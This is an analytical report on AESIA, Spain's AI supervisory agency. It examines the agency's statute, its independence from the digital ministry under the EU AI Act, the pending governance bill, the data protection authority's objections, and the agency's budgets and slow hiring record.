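# AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency: assessments of its independence, capacity and record

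## What AESIA is and who has assessed it

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial, or AESIA) is a public body in A Coruña, in north-western Spain. The Spanish government created it in 2023 to supervise artificial intelligence, and wants it to be the country's main enforcer of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. AESIA belongs to the digital ministry, and much of the argument about it concerns whether a body so close to a ministry can supervise impartially. People have also asked whether it has the money and expertise for the job, and what it has done so far.

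### Origin and functions

Spain began work on the agency before the EU had a law for it to enforce. The 2022 state budget (Law 22/2021 of 28 December 2021) authorised the government to promote a law creating an AI supervision agency. A year later, a law on start-up companies (Law 28/2022) provided for the agency, and the cabinet approved the agency's statute by royal decree on 22 August 2023. The decree's preamble, published in the official gazette (BOE, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto*, 2023), refers to the AI Act as a proposal because the EU institutions were still negotiating it. The government used an urgent procedure for the decree so that Spain would be ready for the upcoming obligations.

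AESIA is a state agency under Spanish law, which means it has its own legal personality, its own assets and autonomy in its management, but remains attached to a ministry. It is attached through the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, the department in charge of AI policy, whose head is also AESIA's president.

Under Article 4 of its statute, the agency must supervise, advise and train public and private bodies, and raise awareness among them, so that they apply national and European AI rules properly. It is also responsible for inspections, checks and sanctions, and for any other functions that European law assigns to it. One stated purpose is to minimise the risks of AI, including risks to privacy, equal treatment and other fundamental rights. Another is the "adequate development and strengthening" of AI systems. The health and labour ministries, the medicines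 agency and the labour inspectorate keep their existing powers.

Much of the text concerns the second purpose. Article 10 lists twelve powers, and supervision and sanction come eleventh. The earlier ones include the promotion of test environments, a voluntary certification scheme for private companies (meant to avoid "overregulation"), the stimulation of the market for innovative AI, and help in running AI programmes. The order has no legal force, but it is relevant to judging the agency's record, because guides and training courses for companies are part of AESIA's job under its statute, even though they are not enforcement.

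### What the AI Act asks of each country

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems (such as those used in hiring or policing), requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest mostly alone. Member states do most of the enforcement. The documentation department of Spain's lower house, the Congress of Deputies, described their role in an August 2026 dossier, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*.

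The AI Act requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. Market surveillance comes from product safety law, where an authority checks products on sale or in use and can order the seller to correct or withdraw them, or impose penalties. Under the AI Act, the products are AI systems. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems, and does not normally examine the systems itself. If a country has several market surveillance authorities, one of them must also act as the single point of contact for the European Commission, other member states and the public.

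According to the Congreso de los Diputados dossier, these authorities must exercise their powers independently and have adequate technical, financial and human resources. Every two years, each member state reports to the Commission on whether they do. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. AESIA would therefore supervise a recruitment tool that a company had built on such a model, while the Commission would supervise whether the model's developer met its own duties.

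The Act takes effect in stages. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules on national authorities and on most penalties followed on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for countries to name their authorities. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

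The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Spanish government says it proposed the ban, with French support.

Most of the work that Spain plans to give AESIA concerns high-risk systems. Because of the postponement, companies do not have to comply with the duties for those systems for at least another year, so AESIA cannot be faulted for not having enforced them. It can be judged on its enforcement of the prohibitions, which have bound companies for almost two years.

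Published accounts conflict on whether AESIA can already impose fines. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that the agency had held full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the government's position. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), a press note of 26 May, explains that the power to sanction requires an act of parliament defining the offences, the penalties and the procedure. AESIA's statute is only a royal decree, and the AI Act leaves those details to national law. The European penalty rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Spanish law that would empower AESIA to apply them is still a bill.

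### The governance bill

The cabinet approved that bill, on the good use and governance of AI, on 26 May 2026. Congress published the full text on 12 June as Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), sent it to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation, and gave deputies until 30 June to table amendments. The August dossier records no stage beyond that referral. In early December 2026 the bill still appears to be before parliament, well over a year after the EU's deadline for naming authorities. Germany was also late, enacting its equivalent law on 28 July 2026, and France and Ireland were still working on theirs in August.

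The government chose to spread market surveillance across many bodies. In its explanatory text, it gives expertise as the main reason and also cites an AI Act rule that supervisors of AI in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes need a special degree of independence. If parliament passes the bill unchanged, the division will be as follows.

| Authority | What it would supervise |
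|---|---|
| AESIA | Bans on manipulative techniques, on exploiting vulnerable people, on social scoring and on inferring emotions at work or in education; high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, education, employment and most essential services; most other emotion recognition; radio equipment; transparency duties |
| AEPD (the data protection authority) and its regional counterparts | Bans on untargeted scraping of facial images and on biometric categorisation by sensitive traits; most other high-risk biometrics; migration, asylum and border control |
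| General Council of the Judiciary | Bans on predicting crime from profiling alone and on most live facial recognition by police in public places; AI in policing and the courts |
| Bank of Spain | Credit scoring by the financial institutions it supervises |
| CNMV (the securities regulator) | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Directorate General of Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
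| Existing product safety authorities | AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices |

AESIA is also the default authority for anything the bill does not allocate. If the EU bans further practices, AESIA supervises them at first, though the cabinet may assign them to another body on a proposal from the Secretariat of State. AESIA would also stand in for any product safety authority that reported a lack of staff, money or technical means. That could add a large and unpredictable amount of work.

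The bill assigns AI systems meant to influence elections to AESIA, but only after the government has changed the agency's legal form to guarantee its independence. The government would have six months from the law's entry into force to start that reform.

For systems outside product safety law, the government gave the role of notifying authority to the Directorate General of Artificial Intelligence, part of the Secretariat of State, rather than to AESIA. The national accreditation body, ENAC, helps evaluate the certifiers. As the single point of contact, AESIA would receive complaints from the public and pass them to the right authority within ten working days. It would also run the regulatory sandbox that the AI Act requires, a supervised programme in which companies test their systems against the rules, and chair a joint commission of all the supervisors. The commission's decisions would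 not bind the judiciary council or the authorities that the law treats as independent, including the AEPD.

Fines would reach €35 million or 7% of turnover for the most serious offences, and €500,000 or 0.5% for the least serious. Public bodies, such as ministries and town councils, would not be fined. If one broke the rules, the supervisor would declare the infringement, reprimand it and order corrections.

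### The assessors and their interests

The government presents AESIA as an achievement and has a political stake in the agency being seen to work. The prime minister's office called Spain the "1º país europeo en tener una agencia de supervisión de la IA" (the first European country to have an AI supervision agency) in its slides for the launch of the bill, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (La Moncloa, 2026). The line appears under a heading about innovation compatible with regulation, and the digital minister, Óscar López, made the same case to the press that day.

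AESIA's own officials make a similar argument. Its director, Alberto Gago, argued in October 2026 that regulation "must become a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation", according to *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026), a report in the Galician technology magazine Código Cero. A month earlier, he said in Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026) that AI was not out of control and needed more transparency to earn trust. Officials know the agency's daily work best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad assessment. Their claims about staff numbers or finished work are more useful than their general assurances because others can check those claims. Parliament can also question officials. Congreso de los Diputados (2026) records that Gago appeared before the economy committee on 30 April 2026, although on a different bill.

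The AEPD is a well-informed critic of AESIA and also a rival. It has long experience of enforcement and can already act against AI systems that process personal data. On 6 October 2026, AEPD (2026) announced warnings to two town councils over plans for video surveillance with AI functions. The governance bill would give it a share of AI supervision, and it will need specialists and public money for that work, just as AESIA will. ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported in June that the bill worried the data protection authority, under a headline warning that "society must be vigilant". The AEPD may well be right about AESIA's weaknesses, but it also stands to gain if parliament moves powers away from AESIA.

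Academic lawyers have less at stake in who gets which powers, though some may have advised one of the bodies concerned. They compare the agency's statute with what European law requires. Civil society groups want strict protection of rights, above all against the state's use of AI, so they tend to judge AESIA against the supervisor they would like to have. Journalists rely heavily on interviews and official announcements. Some of the closest coverage comes from media in Galicia, the region around A Coruña, where the agency is also local news.

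The kind of evidence behind an assessment matters as much as who made it. AESIA's statute shows who may appoint, instruct or dismiss the people who run the agency, and therefore where pressure could come from, but not whether anyone has applied it. Budgets and job advertisements are harder to dispute and show what resources the agency had at a given time, but they go out of date quickly, and a vacancy list is a poor guide to staff quality. Activity reports and published decisions come closest to showing whether supervision happens. But the agency writes most of them itself, and it is easier to count guides and events than to find out whether a company changed a system because of them.

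According to the BOE text, AESIA's statute also provides for some formal outside scrutiny. Each year the agency's president must submit its accounts to the Court of Auditors, through the state comptroller, and send parliament a report on its activities and how far it has met its objectives. The accounts can show how AESIA spent its money, but not whether its supervision works. The activity report covers results, but AESIA's own Governing Council approves it and it reaches parliament through the ministry. Under the governance bill, AESIA would also have to tell the European Commission every two years whether its staff and money were adequate. AESIA would again be judging itself, though the Commission would pass its assessment to the other member states, which could discuss it and make recommendations.

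## Legal analysis of AESIA's independence from the government

European law sets a general standard of independence for all authorities that supervise AI, and a stricter one for those responsible for AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections. The legal debate about AESIA mostly concerns the general standard, because the governance bill would give most of those areas to other bodies.

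### What the law requires

Article 70.1 of the AI Act requires national market surveillance and notifying authorities to exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias. Daniel Jove Villares, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Oviedo, points out in *La gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial* (2025) that each country may otherwise decide how many authorities to have and how to organise them.

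Article 74.8 leaves countries less choice over high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, as well as biometric systems that serve those purposes. Countries must assign these systems either to a data protection authority or to a body set up under equivalent conditions. That is a demanding test, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority for data protection. Under its statute, for example, the AEPD acts with full independence from the government, and its staff may neither seek nor accept instructions from any public or private body.

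Spain's Law 40/2015, which governs the public sector, distinguishes state agencies (Articles 108 bis to 108 sexies) from independent administrative authorities (Articles 109 and 110). State agencies carry out the government's policy programmes. Independent authorities regulate or supervise an economic sector or another activity from outside, and the law must guarantee their independence. Law 40/2015 contains little more detail about these authorities, and the rest depends on the law that creates each one.

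In a paper for a congress of administrative lawyers in January 2024, Agustín Gil Franco described how this category developed. The proceedings were published a year later as *El Derecho Administrativo en la era de la Inteligencia Artificial*, edited by Valcárcel Fernández and Hernández González. From the 1980s, Spain took tasks such as nuclear safety, securities regulation and later data protection out of the normal chain of ministerial command. The aim was to keep party politics out of decisions that ought to be technical. AESIA is a state agency, so it does not belong to this group.

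### Who controls AESIA under its statute

AESIA's statute, as published in the BOE, gives the agency very little protection against political pressure, although a statute could give even a state agency strong protection.

The secretary of state is automatically AESIA's president (Article 12), with no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The cabinet therefore changes AESIA's president whenever it replaces the secretary of state.

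The Governing Council appoints and removes the director, who runs the agency day to day, on the president's proposal. The statute sets no fixed term for the director and lists no grounds for dismissal, so nothing in it would stop the Council from removing a director over an unwelcome decision. The director must have suitable qualifications, particularly in AI, and may not hold another job. These rules guard against incompetence and private conflicts of interest, but they do not protect the director from the government.

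The Council has nine members:

- the secretary of state, as president
- the director
- four officials from the digital ministry
- one official from the finance ministry
- one official from the industry ministry
- one outside expert in AI, whom two advisory bodies jointly propose

The digital minister appoints all the members of the Council except the president. Decisions need a simple majority, and the president breaks ties. The secretary of state and the four digital ministry officials have five of the nine votes, so the ministry can pass any decision alone, including the removal of the director. It could also hold a valid meeting without the other voting members, because the quorum is the president, a non-voting secretary and half of the remaining members. A Control Committee has to verify that the agency acts impartially and independently, but its three members come from the Council, and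 the president proposes them.

The ministry can also give AESIA directions. The director, who decides on sanctions, answers to the president (Article 23) and must run the agency in line with guidelines from the ministry (Article 24). The president may issue directives too. The statute does not distinguish general guidelines from instructions about a particular company, and it has no equivalent of the AEPD's ban on instructions, though in practice the guidelines and directives could be harmless statements of priorities.

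The ministry also influences AESIA less directly, through its funding. The Council drafts a budget, which goes to the digital ministry, then to the finance ministry, and finally to the cabinet and parliament. The two ministries also approve a four-year management contract with AESIA that sets its objectives, maximum staff and resources. Part of the managers' pay depends on meeting the objectives, so they would have a financial reason to prefer courses and guides to inspections if the contract gave those more weight. AESIA may also accept private donations and sponsorship, which raises a separate question about its independence from industry.

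Some rules do protect the agency. A company that wants to challenge a decision by the president, the Council or the director can go straight to court but cannot appeal to the minister, so the ministry has no formal way to overturn a fine on appeal. The managers below the director must be career civil servants, who keep that status if they lose the post. But these protections matter most after a decision has been made or below the top level, and the ministry has the greatest influence over the person who decides whether to act.

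### Promoter and supervisor

This is more serious because the secretary of state, who is in charge of promoting AI in Spain, also presides over the body that would have to order companies to withdraw unlawful systems. Jove Villares points out that the agency's own mandate is also double. The first function listed in its initial action plan, the *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), is to carry out public policy on AI, "specifically" through supervision.

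Advising and training companies can conflict with supervising them, although many regulators properly do both. A secretary of state who has publicly backed a company or an AI programme would have a political reason to hope that AESIA found nothing wrong with it. The same is true of the state's own systems, since public bodies often use the high-risk AI that AESIA would supervise. An investigation of a ministry's system would be led by a director whom other members of the government could remove.

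The bill would also make a directorate of the same Secretariat the notifying authority. An early draft gave this role to the whole Secretariat, and the government's later decision to move it to the directorate makes little difference to independence. Article 70.1 also applies to notifying authorities, and a directorate inside a ministry is even less separate from the government than AESIA is. If AESIA found a serious fault in a certified system, the finding would also cast doubt on the certifier, which the department of AESIA's own president had approved.

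### The academic criticism

Lorenzo Cotino, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Valencia, made the most direct criticism. In a chapter of *Derecho y Tecnologías*, edited by Casas Baamonde and Pérez del Prado (2025), he concluded that AESIA did not fully meet the independence criteria of the AI Act or the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which requires supervisory bodies to act independently and impartially. He worked from the versions of both texts available in March 2024.

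Cotino mainly argues that organisational dependence leads to dependence in the agency's actual work. The statute describes AESIA as autonomous and technically independent, but it also places the director under the secretary of state, a political appointee. Cotino considers the statute's general declarations of independence insufficient to offset this.

He also gave reasons to accept a lower standard of independence. The authorities that supervise lifts, vehicles and toys are not independent either, although people's lives can depend on their work, and this had caused no significant problems so far. The AEPD or the judiciary council would supervise the areas closest to fundamental rights, such as policing and justice, and AESIA was unlikely to rule on individuals' claims about their rights. But in his view EU law requires more independence the closer an authority's work comes to fundamental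 rights or consumer protection, and AESIA would be a central authority whose work affected many of those rights. On balance, he thought it needed more independence than its rules provided.

Cotino wrote, in support of his argument, that the government had not created AESIA as a state agency under Article 108 bis of Law 40/2015. This is wrong, because Article 1 of AESIA's statute places it under those provisions. The error does little to weaken his argument, which rests on the secretary of state's control over the director, because state agency status does not remove that control.

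Cotino wrote his analysis before he took his current post as head of the AEPD, so it is hard to dismiss as a rival agency's complaint. He also criticised how AESIA is set up even though he listed an agreement with the Secretariat of State among the research projects behind the chapter.

Gil Franco went further and argued that AESIA should be an independent administrative authority overseen by parliament. His main evidence was a provision of the 2022 budget law, under which the agency would act with "full organic and functional independence" from public administrations and be objective, transparent and impartial. He took this to mean that parliament wanted an independent authority. He also argued that parliamentary oversight was necessary because AI could affect privacy, free expression and other fundamental rights.

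The budget law is less clear than Gil Franco suggested. According to the preamble in the BOE, the same provision described the future body as a state agency, so parliament seems to have asked for full independence and for a legal form that does not provide it. The government kept the legal form, but the 2023 statute, which Gil Franco's paper does not discuss, provided only for "technical independence". His argument therefore does little to prove that Spain had to choose another legal form. It better supports the claim that the government delivered less independence than parliament had been told to expect.

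In the initial action plan, AESIA says the state agency form was essential because it allowed more administrative agility and flexible management while keeping the usual financial controls. An annex covers the alternatives that the government considered before creating the agency. Agility is a reasonable aim for a new body that has to hire specialists and sign contracts, but the argument concerns efficient management and does not explain how AESIA would resist pressure from the ministry.

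### The data protection authority's objections

The AEPD was instead concerned about its own independence from AESIA. Its legal service reviewed a draft of the governance bill in opinion 0005/2026 (AEPD, 2026). The draft made the AEPD one of the market surveillance authorities but put AESIA at the centre of the system. According to the legal service, several of AESIA's coordinating powers would make the AEPD, an independent authority, depend on one that is not independent.

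The first problem was that AESIA could give other supervisors technical assistance under agreements with them, which could include processing cases and even exercising public powers. The AEPD wanted the law to exclude independent authorities from this. An agreement needs the consent of both sides, but the government had assumed that the new supervisory work would cost nothing, partly because other authorities could turn to AESIA for technical help. An authority without money for its own specialists might have little choice but to sign.

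The draft exempted independent authorities from the joint commission's decisions. The AEPD welcomed this and asked for the exemption to be extended to coordination measures that AESIA adopted by itself. It also objected to AESIA's proposed power to adopt measures after serious incidents, which could conflict with the AEPD's own power to order provisional measures for the systems it supervised.

The third objection concerned anonymous reports. People could complain openly to any market surveillance authority, but the anonymous channel would belong to AESIA, which would pass reports on. The AEPD argued that AESIA would in practice decide whether a case began. If an employee anonymously reported an unlawful biometric system, the AEPD might never hear of it. The lawyers proposed that independent authorities should run their own channels. The objection is the most convincing of the three, because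 a supervisor cannot investigate a report that another body has held back.

In the opinion, the AEPD also objects to the ministry's role. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority certifies certain high-risk biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use. The AEPD would then be a certifier, and the draft allowed the notifying authority, a directorate of the digital ministry, to supervise and punish certifiers. The directorate could therefore have imposed penalties on the data protection authority. The AEPD asked the government to remove that power, at least for independent authorities.

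The government changed the division of work before it sent the bill to parliament, and at least one change was what the AEPD had wanted. The draft had made the AEPD responsible for the bans on predicting crime from profiling and on live facial recognition by police, and for other AI in law enforcement. The AEPD suggested giving this work to the bodies that already supervise data processing in the justice system, and the bill gives most of it to the judiciary council. The bill keeps the directorate's role as notifying authority and the exemption from the joint commission's decisions.

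### The case for the current arrangement

AESIA's statute guarantees technical independence, and Article 8 of the text in the BOE adds that the agency will act "with full autonomy" in carrying out its functions. The article bases technical independence on the training, specialisation, professionalism and individual responsibility of the staff, so an inspector could rely on it when refusing to change a technical finding. It would be less useful to a director who had lost the Council's support.

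A better defence rests on the wording of Article 70.1, which covers how authorities exercise their powers and does not prescribe their legal form. Cotino supports this reading with the drafting history: the European Parliament proposed amendments that would have required "total independence", but the final wording is milder. Jove Villares adds that market surveillance authorities mainly check the quality of products, whereas a data protection authority's main purpose is to guarantee rights. On this view, a state agency can comply with the Act as long as nobody interferes with its decisions.

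The argument probably shows that Spain was free to choose a state agency, but it does not show that Spain was free to adopt this statute, which makes a serving member of the government president and sets no limits on the director's removal. Cotino notes that the EU's Court of Justice has tended to interpret independence broadly, even outside data protection, though he accepts that the case law is less settled where fundamental rights are not involved. The Court could still take the less strict view of Article 70.1.

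Jove Villares also notes that the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission and has no comparable duty of independence. The Office can demand documents from companies and evaluate their models, and the Commission can fine them. He calls the arrangement a bad precedent because the EU does not apply to itself the standard it sets for member states. He means this as a criticism of the EU, but defenders of AESIA could also use it, and it makes it harder for the Commission to criticize Spain over AESIA's independence. It gives Spain no legal excuse, however, since Article 70.1 binds national authorities whatever the Commission does.

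Cotino, Gil Franco and the AEPD's lawyers all argue from the text of the rules about what the government could do, and none cites a case in which the ministry told AESIA how to decide. Their work therefore supports the conclusion that AESIA is formally dependent on the government, but not that the government has interfered. The government has also had little opportunity to interfere in the most important decisions, because AESIA still lacks the law it needs to impose fines under the AI Act. Interference can also be hard to see from outside, since a director who knows that the ministry controls the post may avoid a difficult case without being told to.

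The government has accepted part of the criticism in its own bill. Under the bill, AESIA could supervise election-related AI, which falls under the stricter standard of Article 74.8, only after a reform of its legal form. To meet the objections to the current statute, the reform would have to give AESIA a president from outside the government, a director with a fixed term whom the Council could remove only on stated grounds, and a ban on instructions like the one that applies to the AEPD.

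## What budgets, hiring records and interviews show about capacity

Article 70.3 of the AI Act requires member states to give their supervisors adequate money, staff and infrastructure. Each authority must always have enough staff with in-depth knowledge of AI, data and computing, who also understand data protection, cybersecurity, risks to fundamental rights, health and safety, and the relevant standards and laws. Member states must reassess these needs every year. The article sets no minimum budget or number of staff, so a low headcount may suggest a breach but cannot prove one.

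### Planned and actual resources

The government set aside €5 million in the 2022 budget to start the agency, according to the trade news site ESMARTCITY. In its initial action plan, AESIA refers to another €5 million in the 2023 budget, of which it expected to use less than a third that year. For 2024, it estimated €2.51 million for staff and €2.49 million for everything else, basing the second figure on criteria such as office space per employee and the spending of other agencies. The two add up to almost exactly €5 million, so the planners may have fitted their estimates to the money available.

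The first public estimate of AESIA's staff comes from *What to expect from Europe's first AI oversight agency* (2023), an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. It reported that the government expected 40 employees in the autumn of 2022.

| Date | Plan or result | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Government estimate | 40 | €5 million |
| 2023 | Action plan | 23 | €1.45 million |
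| From 2024 | Action plan | 41 | €5 million |
| Summer 2024 | Result | First employees arrive | |
| August 2025 | Result | About 30 | |
| July 2026 | Result | 15 permanent posts awarded | |

The agency therefore started about a year late, and after another year it had roughly three quarters of its planned staff. AESIA (2025) gave the August 2025 staffing figure as a sign of progress and said the agency was still recruiting "multidisciplinary professional profiles" through open competitions. Recruitment continued, and on 6 May 2026 BOE (2026) published another AESIA resolution in its section on competitions for public posts.

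The 15 permanent posts cannot simply be added to the earlier 30, because some of the successful candidates may already have worked at AESIA. At least four of them had also competed for temporary jobs there in 2025. Other employees may have left.

Only 15 of the 41 posts in the plan were in the two technical departments. Another nine were in the director's office, and 17 were in administration, finance, personnel and legal affairs. Across all departments, nine of the posts were for secretaries. The revised plan of August 2024 describes a separate department for investigating and supervising AI systems, with an initial staff of three: a head, a specialist and a secretary. Some of the administrative posts would contribute to enforcement, since the general secretariat assesses proposed fines, but a department of three could not have inspected much.

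The €5 million figures date from the agency's early years, and its 2026 budget may be quite different. On 25 August 2026, the cabinet changed the limits on how much AESIA may commit from future years' budgets, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). The change allows AESIA to sign multi-year agreements and service contracts, which makes outside help easier to buy but does not by itself give the agency more money.

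### Sixteen months to hire fifteen people

The best-documented example of AESIA's hiring is a competition for 19 permanent employees, to be hired on employment contracts rather than as civil servants. The agency opened it on 25 March 2025 with its *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia* (2025). Nine posts were for general graduates. The rest were for specialists in computing (three), mathematics, industry, energy and the environment, regulated sectors, AI innovation, communications and institutional relations. Applicants first took a multiple-choice exam, which counted for 60% of the result. Experience, qualifications and an interview made up the other 40%.

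AESIA approved the final list of applicants in June 2025, three months after the call. It did not publish provisional scores for experience and qualifications until nine months later, in late March 2026, in its *Valoración provisional de la primera fase de concurso* (2026). By then, 30 candidates remained for the nine graduate posts, five for the three computing posts and one for the mathematics post. The posts for regulated sectors, industry, and energy and the environment had no candidates left.

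AESIA's director awarded 15 of the 19 posts on 1 July 2026 (*Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia*, 2026). The three sector posts and one of the two graduate posts for people with disabilities stayed empty. AESIA had plenty of graduate candidates but could not use the money to hire more of them, because the competition rules did not allow it to move unfilled posts from one profile to another. According to AESIA's *Nota informativa formalización de contratos proceso selectivo* (2026), the new employees were due to sign their contracts on 3 August. They then had to complete a six-month trial period.

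The empty posts matter for supervision. The specialists in industry and energy would have analysed AI systems in those sectors and supported inspections. The adviser on regulated sectors would have designed joint supervision with the other market surveillance authorities, a central task because the governance bill divides the work among so many bodies.

AESIA can hire faster than it did in its competition for permanent staff. It opened a competition for temporary staff on 7 March 2025 and had provisional scores for 42 candidates by 11 July, according to its *Valoración provisional de la primera fase de concurso* (2025). The permanent competition took a year to reach the same point, partly because it began with an exam. Public employment law also requires open competition and time for objections, and AESIA stayed within the two years its own rules allowed.

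If AESIA opened a similar competition in December 2026 and it took as long, the new staff would arrive in April 2028, four months after the main duties for high-risk systems begin to apply.

### Pay, location and expertise

The 2025 call offered €73,440 a year for most posts and €91,800 for the three advisers, more than the roughly €67,000 the earlier plan had assumed for comparable contracts. Pay for the 15 people the agency hired comes to about €1.14 million a year before social security contributions, close to half of what the plan had allowed for all 41 employees.

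Pay does not seem to explain all the vacancies. AESIA filled its three computing posts at the lower rate but could not fill its regulated-sectors post at the higher one. That post required eight years' experience in those sectors, a degree in a field such as engineering or mathematics, and advanced English, a combination few people are likely to have. The pay scale also reflects priorities: the communications adviser, whose job description includes designing and running an AI safety institute, earns €18,360 more than a computing specialist.

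The evidence on how location affects hiring is weaker. According to ESMARTCITY (2022), the government argued that the agency would help Galicia attract and keep qualified workers and resist depopulation. AESIA was more cautious in its own plan. It expected that many of the first 23 employees would have to move to A Coruña, called for incentives to persuade them, and told managers to quickly replace anyone who refused. It set aside about €281,000 for relocation in 2024, more than a tenth of all spending other than pay. These measures show that the planners expected a problem. The short lists of specialists in 2026 fit that expectation, but demanding requirements and a slow competition could have produced them anywhere in Spain.

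AESIA's offices are also temporary. Staff began working in A Coruña in February 2025 on one floor of the Casa de Veeduría, which Casadomo (2025) described as a temporary seat while the permanent one was being renovated. In August 2026, AESIA still asked new employees to sign their contracts there.

In its 2025 hiring call, AESIA promised staff with high technical competence and a strong focus on innovation and ethics. The requirements support the claim of technical competence, since candidates for the computing posts needed five years' experience in their field and three in designing and managing AI projects. The focus on innovation and ethics is less certain, because none of the six candidates for the computing and mathematics posts had earned points for training in AI ethics or AI law in the provisional scores.

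However, those scores are a poor measure of ability. They count certificates and months of work, so a candidate who had learned the AI Act on the job could get no points for it. Headcounts are worse, because they weight an experienced auditor and a recent graduate equally. Only the quality of AESIA's inspections could show whether it does good work, whether it has 30 people or 60.

### AlgorithmWatch's investigation and what came after

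The journalist Pablo Jiménez Arandia wrote the AlgorithmWatch investigation in February 2023, six months before the agency had a statute. He read public tenders and interviewed government officials, researchers and activists. Overall, he judged that the plan was "very industry-friendly" and left civil society little room.

The government used tenders to buy parts of the agency's design from outside. In December 2022, it sought a contractor to define the agency's internal processes and the professional profiles it needed. Other planned work included a voluntary national AI seal, a plan to protect vulnerable groups, and a "risk observation laboratory" that would carry out informal audits. The consultancy Deloitte and the association OdiseIA had already drafted guides for companies. David Cabo, co-director of the transparency foundation Civio, objected that an agency needs to accumulate knowledge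 to watch others. He argued that if the government used tenders instead of hiring civil servants, "that knowledge is not going to stay within the ...".

Carme Artigas, then secretary of state for digitalisation, wanted to automate as much of the monitoring as possible. The government had commissioned a web tool that would analyse code and data sets and let companies assess their own systems. Amparo Alonso Betanzos, an AI researcher on the government's advisory board, saw limits to this. Software can measure things such as the data a system collects and the variables it uses, but assessing how people interact with the system is much harder to automate. A hiring tool might pass every check on its data and still do harm because recruiters accept its rankings without question.

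The 40 planned employees were all to be state officials with technical, administrative or legal backgrounds. Judith Membrives, a digital rights activist, asked how such a staff could observe the social impact of AI without anyone from the humanities or social sciences. Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, a legal adviser to Artigas, did not rule out bringing in outside professionals, but said a public body would find it hard to justify them. He also said the government hoped to raise the €5 million budget if the finance ministry agreed. He said it might let AESIA keep the fines it collected, which would have given the agency a financial reason to impose them.

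In September 2022, more than fifty organisations, including Civio, the collective Algorights and a group that defends platform workers, published a letter asking to take part in designing the agency. Artigas and her team met several of their representatives some weeks later. Participants told AlgorithmWatch that she had dismissed the idea, and four months later the government had not contacted them again. Albert Sabater, who directs an AI ethics observatory in Catalonia, argued that citizens wanted a say while systems were being designed, not only after something had gone wrong.

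Many of these critics had asked for a role and not received one, which may have influenced their view. Much of the critics' account is supported by the documents, but the documents describe intentions, some of which changed.

AESIA has since opened posts to people outside the civil service, which Ruiz de Toledo had thought would be difficult. It has done less to address Membrives's objection. None of the nine job profiles in the 2025 competition was specifically for a social scientist or an ethicist, though some of the general graduates may have such a background.

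Cabo's objection is also still partly valid. The 2024 estimates included €1.17 million for studies and technical work, almost half of all spending other than pay. In Spanish budgets, that heading normally covers payments to outside firms. Buying specialist tests can be sensible for a small agency, but only if its own staff know enough to judge the results. The permanent employees who joined in 2026 should help with that.

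The government's fullest answer on social expertise is the Ideas Laboratory, which AESIA presented in A Coruña on 9 April 2026. Its advisory committee has about thirty experts, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026). They come from universities, business associations such as CEOE and Adigital, and the trade unions UGT and CCOO. In its first year the committee is to discuss the effect of AI on women's image and dignity, disinformation, children and work. The Women's Institute, a public equality body, is a permanent observer.

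The committee of outside advisers gives AESIA access to knowledge its staff may lack, but it does not fully meet the request made in the 2022 letter. It came more than three years after the letter, when the agency's design was settled, and its role is to reflect and suggest initiatives. The ministry's announcement lists employers' groups and unions but none of the digital rights organisations that AlgorithmWatch had named. Outside advisers also do not count as the permanently available staff that Article 70.3 requires.

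### The data protection authority's bill

The governance bill revived the dispute about resources. The government assumed that the new work would cost nothing, and justified this in the draft's impact assessment by saying that AESIA already had the staff to help other supervisors under agreements with them.

AEPD's lawyers replied in their 2026 opinion that this assumption was incompatible with Article 70.3. Technical analysis is only part of supervision. An authority must also handle complaints, advise companies, record incidents, conduct inspections, withdraw products and warn the public, and the government had provided no money for any of this. The lawyers added that the problem affected every supervisor, including those that are not legally independent. The argument is convincing, because an agreement with AESIA adds no staff and only moves work to an agency that has its own to do.

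When the AEPD saw the first draft of the bill, it calculated that it would need a new AI department with 31 posts and 7 support posts, at an estimated cost of €3 million. It asked for another 7 posts and €450,000 to cover the further powers in the later draft.

The AEPD's first request alone, for 38 posts, exceeded AESIA's entire staff of about 30 in August 2025 and came close to the 41 in AESIA's plan. Yet the AEPD would supervise a narrower set of systems than AESIA, which might also have to stand in for product safety regulators. Under AESIA's plan, 41 people would be enough only if its responsibilities did not grow.

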